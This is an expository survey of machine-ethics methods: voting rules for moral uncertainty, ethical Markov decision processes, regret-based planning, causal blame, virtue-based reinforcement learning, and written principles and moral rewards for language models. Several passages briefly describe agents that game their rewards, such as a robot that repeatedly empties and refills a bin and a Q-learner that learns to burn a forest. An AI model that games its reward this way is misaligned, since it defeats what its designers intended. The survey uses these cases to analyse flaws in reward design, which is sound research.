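Their test cases are versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian reward subtracts 1 for each person harmed. The deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes, and it treats pushing as worse than switching. With five people in the group, the rewards are:

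| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average | Average if deontology's scores are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each reward by its theory's credence and add the results. If both credences are 50%, the agent chooses the switch, which is a sensible compromise. But scores of −40, −10 and 0 would represent deontology's preferences just as well, and with those scores the agent does nothing.

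Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there may be no fact about which scale is right. The utilitarian scores count victims, and the deontological scores measure something like the agent's responsibility for the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman also mention a more optimistic view, that a common scale exists and researchers could infer it from experts' judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty.

### Voting instead of adding

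Without a common scale, a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Variance voting achieves this by shifting each theory's scores so that their average is zero, then dividing them by their standard deviation. For a single decision with the scores above, the result is:

| Option | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
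| Switch | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Multiplying deontology's scores by ten no longer changes the result, because their standard deviation grows by the same factor. The switch wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. For agents that make many decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman replace the scores with expected returns and average the variance over the states the agent encounters. A theory's vote then counts for more in decisions where more is at stake according to that theory.

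Their other method, Nash voting, trains a separate learner to represent each theory. All learners have the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and each theory's credence scales its learner's votes. In a single trolley problem, each learner casts all its votes on its preferred option, so the option preferred by a theory with a credence of 51% always wins. The agent never chooses the switch, however good a compromise it is. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes follows, the learners save some votes if little is at stake in the first.

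Variance voting has a different fault, which is that adding an option both theories rank last can change the agent's choice between the other options. In a simpler case, the agent can let the trolley hit five people or divert it to hit one. These options score −5 and −1 under utilitarianism, and 0 and −1 under deontology. In a single decision, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. A third option, pressing a button that harms a huge number of people, scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Adding it raises the credence needed for diverting the trolley to 89%, because the utilitarian scores are then so spread out that the difference between one victim and five has little effect. In the experiments, adding the button also made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

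Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness must either let irrelevant options affect the result, sometimes choose an option over one that every voter prefers, or give all the power to one voter. Picking a moral theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to the credences, would be dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favoured a catastrophic action, the agent would have a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 decisions.

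The outcome can also depend on how the designer counts theories, just as it depended on the number of norms for the patient who fell at night. Suppose that deontology has a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%, that each theory's budget equals its credence, and that casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Utilitarianism then casts √0.6 = 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 = 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, they cast 2√0.2 = 0.89 votes together and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and scaling its votes by its credence instead.

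The experiments used small grid worlds, hand-written scores and one training run for each variant. They illustrate the properties of the voting rules but do not show whether either rule leads to acceptable behaviour in a realistic setting.

### Duty and consequences in a signature

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that their definition is neutral between duty and consequences. This is true in that a designer can write either theory's verdict on the trolley problem as a signature. A deontologist would prohibit diverting the trolley, and a utilitarian would give diverting it a positive score. But one signature cannot include both verdicts, because a prohibited action must have a negative score. The designer has to settle the dispute in advance or treat the theories as two values and rank them, in which case the lower-ranked value never overrides the higher.

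Utilitarianism is also hard to express. If each death scores −0.1, letting the trolley run scores −0.5 and diverting it scores −0.1. The ethical reward replaces both negative scores with zero, so the agent has no reason to divert the trolley. The designer could give the diversion a score of 0.4 for the four lives saved, but the agent would then gain reward from emergencies, as the cleaning robot does from litter.

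An ethical policy is defined as one that never breaks a norm, whatever the consequences, and performs as much praiseworthy action as possible. The first requirement is that of a strict deontologist, and the second resembles utilitarianism at its most demanding. Where no ethical policy exists, the ethical reward leads the agent to minimise the total discounted penalty for violations. With γ = 0.7, an agent would break a norm now, for a penalty of 1, to avoid breaking norms at the next two steps, for a discounted penalty of 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19. Many deontologists would object that one may not do wrong now to avoid doing more wrong later.

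### Scoring what happens

A signature scores actions, but consequences depend on what happens after the agent acts. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores transitions between states. An ethical context first labels each value as positive, negative or neutral for the agent. Honesty might be positive and greed negative, while obedience could be either. For each value, a transition then gets 1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if it does neither.

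Promoting a negative value counts as causing harm, and demoting it later counts as repairing harm. Likewise, the agent causes good by promoting a positive value and undoes good by demoting it. The agent first minimises

harm caused − (1 − ε) × harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among the policies that do best on this measure, it chooses the one that causes the most good, after a deduction for good undone. The paper compares three policies, for which ε = 0.1 gives:

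| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Blue is best, although red does the most good. Without ε, blue and green would tie, and the agent could do harm freely as long as it repaired the damage.

This model solves two problems with the Barcelona group's formalism. Whether a push is a "hit" no longer depends on how the designer names the action, because the transition includes the result. A robot also gains nothing by repeatedly emptying and refilling a bin, because the deduction for undoing good is slightly larger than the credit for restoring it.

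However, the scores don't reflect how much harm is done. A transition in which the trolley kills five people gets the same 1 for causing death as one in which it kills one person. Stojanovski and colleagues also leave the ranking of values to future work. Because harm comes strictly first, their agent would give up any amount of good to avoid one more harmful transition.

### Looking back from each outcome

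All these methods handle chance by taking averages. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) object in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that this can give results people would reject. For instance, if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries count the same as one death.

Their alternative comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggests imagining how we would judge a decision after each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret the missed chance. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable at the time.

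Kolker and colleagues turn this into a planning method and apply it to a well-known dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals insulin from his neighbour Carla, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death scores −10, stealing has an expected score of −5 and waiting −8.4, so a utilitarian would steal. An absolute rule against stealing requires Hal to wait.

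An outcome counts against a policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy could have led to something better and was foreseeably the better choice. Every outcome of stealing violates the rule, so the total probability of outcomes that count against stealing is 1. The only outcomes that count against waiting are those in which Hal dies, which have a total probability of 0.84. Under this method, Hal should therefore wait.

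The method needs no common scale, but it gives absolute rules a large advantage. Even if stealing were certain to save both lives, its total would be 1, and the method would still choose waiting, which totals 0.84. A certain theft counts for more than a probable death because the method considers only how likely each is, not how serious.

In a larger version of the dilemma, the planner did choose theft. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin and has to survive for 200 minutes, so he will almost certainly die if he waits. With one theory for Hal's welfare and an equally ranked one for Carla's, the total for stealing was 0.109. Adding the rule against theft raised it only to 0.237, presumably because Hal usually dies before he finds the insulin. When the rule allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two possible sums as payment and the total fell to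 0.147. When Carla's welfare ranked first, he had to wait.

Kolker and colleagues also let the designer set a budget for what the agent may spend before it reaches its own goal, a limit that ethical embedding lacks. Without a budget, an ethical investment system might donate to charity until it was bankrupt.

### Penalties for what the agent caused

An average also doesn't reflect who caused an outcome. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, describes a camper who gets a reward of 10 for making a fire in a safe place and 20 for making one in an unsafe place, which is easier to reach. The unsafe fire burns down the forest, for a penalty of 100. But a pyromaniac would burn it down anyway, so the camper's total is −90 for the safe place and −80 for the unsafe one, and a Q-learning agent therefore learns to burn down the forest.

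Herlau's remedy is to multiply the penalty by the agent's blame, a number from 0 to 1. The designer supplies a causal model of how the camper, the pyromaniac and the fire are related. If the forest burns, a formal definition of causation identifies the causes. The unsafe campfire counts as one even when the pyromaniac would have been enough, because the forest would have depended on the campfire if the pyromaniac had stayed at home. The blame for each cause is

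1 − (expected time until the cause occurs) / (longest time the agent could have delayed it)

and the largest of these numbers multiplies the penalty. In the experiment, the agent learned a blame of 0.989 for its own unsafe fire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's. The unsafe place is then worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and the safe one 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The agent learned to camp safely.

A norm against unsafe campfires would have the same effect without needing a causal model. Causal blame is more useful when the designer can name the bad outcome but not every action that might lead to it. But the formula does not quite fit Herlau's principle that agents are to blame only for what they cause. If calling the police would delay the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 100 and the agent does nothing, its blame for the fire is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. Herlau calls this notion of blame rudimentary and leaves intentions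 to future work.

### Virtues as lasting habits

Virtue ethics begins with character rather than single actions. An honest person reliably tells the truth, even when lying would be advantageous. In December 2025, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* proposed that designers of learning agents should aim to give them stable dispositions. It argues that rule-based methods require someone to write down the principles in advance, cope badly with ambiguous or changing situations, and do not build lasting habits. It also argues that methods with a single reward hide trade-offs between values and encourage agents to exploit the reward.

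The paper suggests testing whether good behaviour survives a change in incentives or partners. An agent trained by ethical embedding could easily fail this test, because it may behave well only while that is in its interest. In Rodríguez Soto's simplified civility game, the reward is 10 for arriving early and 5 for arriving late, and an ethical weight of 3 makes the agent always take the garbage to the bin. If the reward for arriving early rises to 20 and the agent keeps learning, it will always throw the garbage at its neighbour, because 20 − 3 is more than 5 + 3.

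One of the proposed remedies is affinity-based learning, which penalises the agent for departing from a model of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

expected return − λL

where L is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the model's. Suppose the virtuous model uses the bin 90% of the time and λ is 25. In the civility game without ethical rewards, the agent then uses the bin 80% of the time, and 60% of the time after early arrival starts to pay 20. Its civility declines gradually instead of disappearing. On the other hand, it throws garbage at its neighbour one time in five even under the original incentives. A model that always used the bin would not fully solve this, because the agent would match it exactly only if λ were infinite. A disposition of this kind therefore lasts longer than one that depends on a narrow margin of reward, but it comes without a guarantee.

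The other proposals are to let agents learn from imperfect role models, to give each virtue its own reward, and to draw on more ethical traditions. Drawing on Daoism, for instance, might mean rewarding actions that interfere little and are easy to reverse.

Multi-objective rewards already meet the demand for visible trade-offs, at least for the designer. The Barcelona group computes a separate return for each value, and the convex hull shows what each policy gives up. But an embedded agent receives only the weighted sum, and having several rewards does not by itself make behaviour last. The paper asks whether all ethical guidance must eventually be reduced to one number. Affinity-based learning also maximises a single number, but its penalty differs from an ordinary reward because it depends on how often the agent takes an action, not just on which action it takes.

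The proposals are a research agenda and include no experiments. Earlier researchers tested affinity-based learning in a simple environment inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, where a larger λ made a single agent choose the virtuous action more often.

### Written principles for language models

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are used in too many situations for anyone to list the norms and score the actions for each one, so their developers describe in ordinary language the behaviour they want.

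OpenAI introduced the current version of its description, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). This version is meant to have models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

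The document also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Only the Spec can contain rules of the highest rank. Users can explicitly override principles of lower rank, and guidelines are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit instruction. This ranking resembles the priorities among rules in defeasible logic. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

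Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. Its January 2026 document, *Claude's constitution*, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as deontological and the constitution as closer to virtue ethics. He thinks the October update may have widened the difference, because OpenAI removed sections that told its models to love humanity and be curious.

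A text affects a model's behaviour only once developers use it in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations, produce answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers. Preference-based learning needs this kind of ranking data, and here a model makes the comparisons instead of people. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods.

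### Judgement and checking

Prose covers cases its writers did not foresee. An instruction to let patients sleep but help anyone in danger applies to a fall, a fire or a choking fit, whereas a signature needs a precondition for each. Prose can also describe how to weigh considerations. The Model Spec discusses a user who wants to send an angry email and may regret it later. The model can mention the possible regret but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision, a distinction that a score for "send the email" could not express.

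The disadvantage of written principles is that compliance is hard to check. In a small environment, a designer can calculate whether a policy's normative return is exactly zero. No such calculation exists for "act with care", and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer meets that standard. No theorem connects the text to what the model learns, either. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, which is useful but covers only the departures Anthropic finds. A model that misreads a principle may also repeat the mistake in the training data it writes.

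Writing principles in prose does not remove the need to make trade-offs. Mowshowitz points out that the five values in the Model Spec often conflict, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases.

But checking a signature is less useful if the signature is wrong. The robot that keeps emptying and refilling a bin passes every formal test of civility, even though anyone who knows what the word means can see that it is not being civil.

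### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can also train a language model directly on a moral reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this with Gemma 2, a small model, as it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote the rewards by hand instead of deriving them from people's preferences. A deontological reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. A utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

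The deontological reward amounts to a single norm with a precondition, and it gives the model no reason to cooperate with someone who has just defected. The utilitarian reward does give it a reason. For example, with the payoffs that Sierra and colleagues used for this game, cooperating raises the players' combined payoff by 3 whatever the other player does. But the utilitarian reward does not fit the 2022 definition of a moral value, because the same move earns a different amount depending on the other player's choice.

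Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other simple games. Because these games also had two players and two moves to choose from, this is a much smaller step than going from written principles to everyday conversation. However, anyone can read the rewards and count how often the model breaks the rule.
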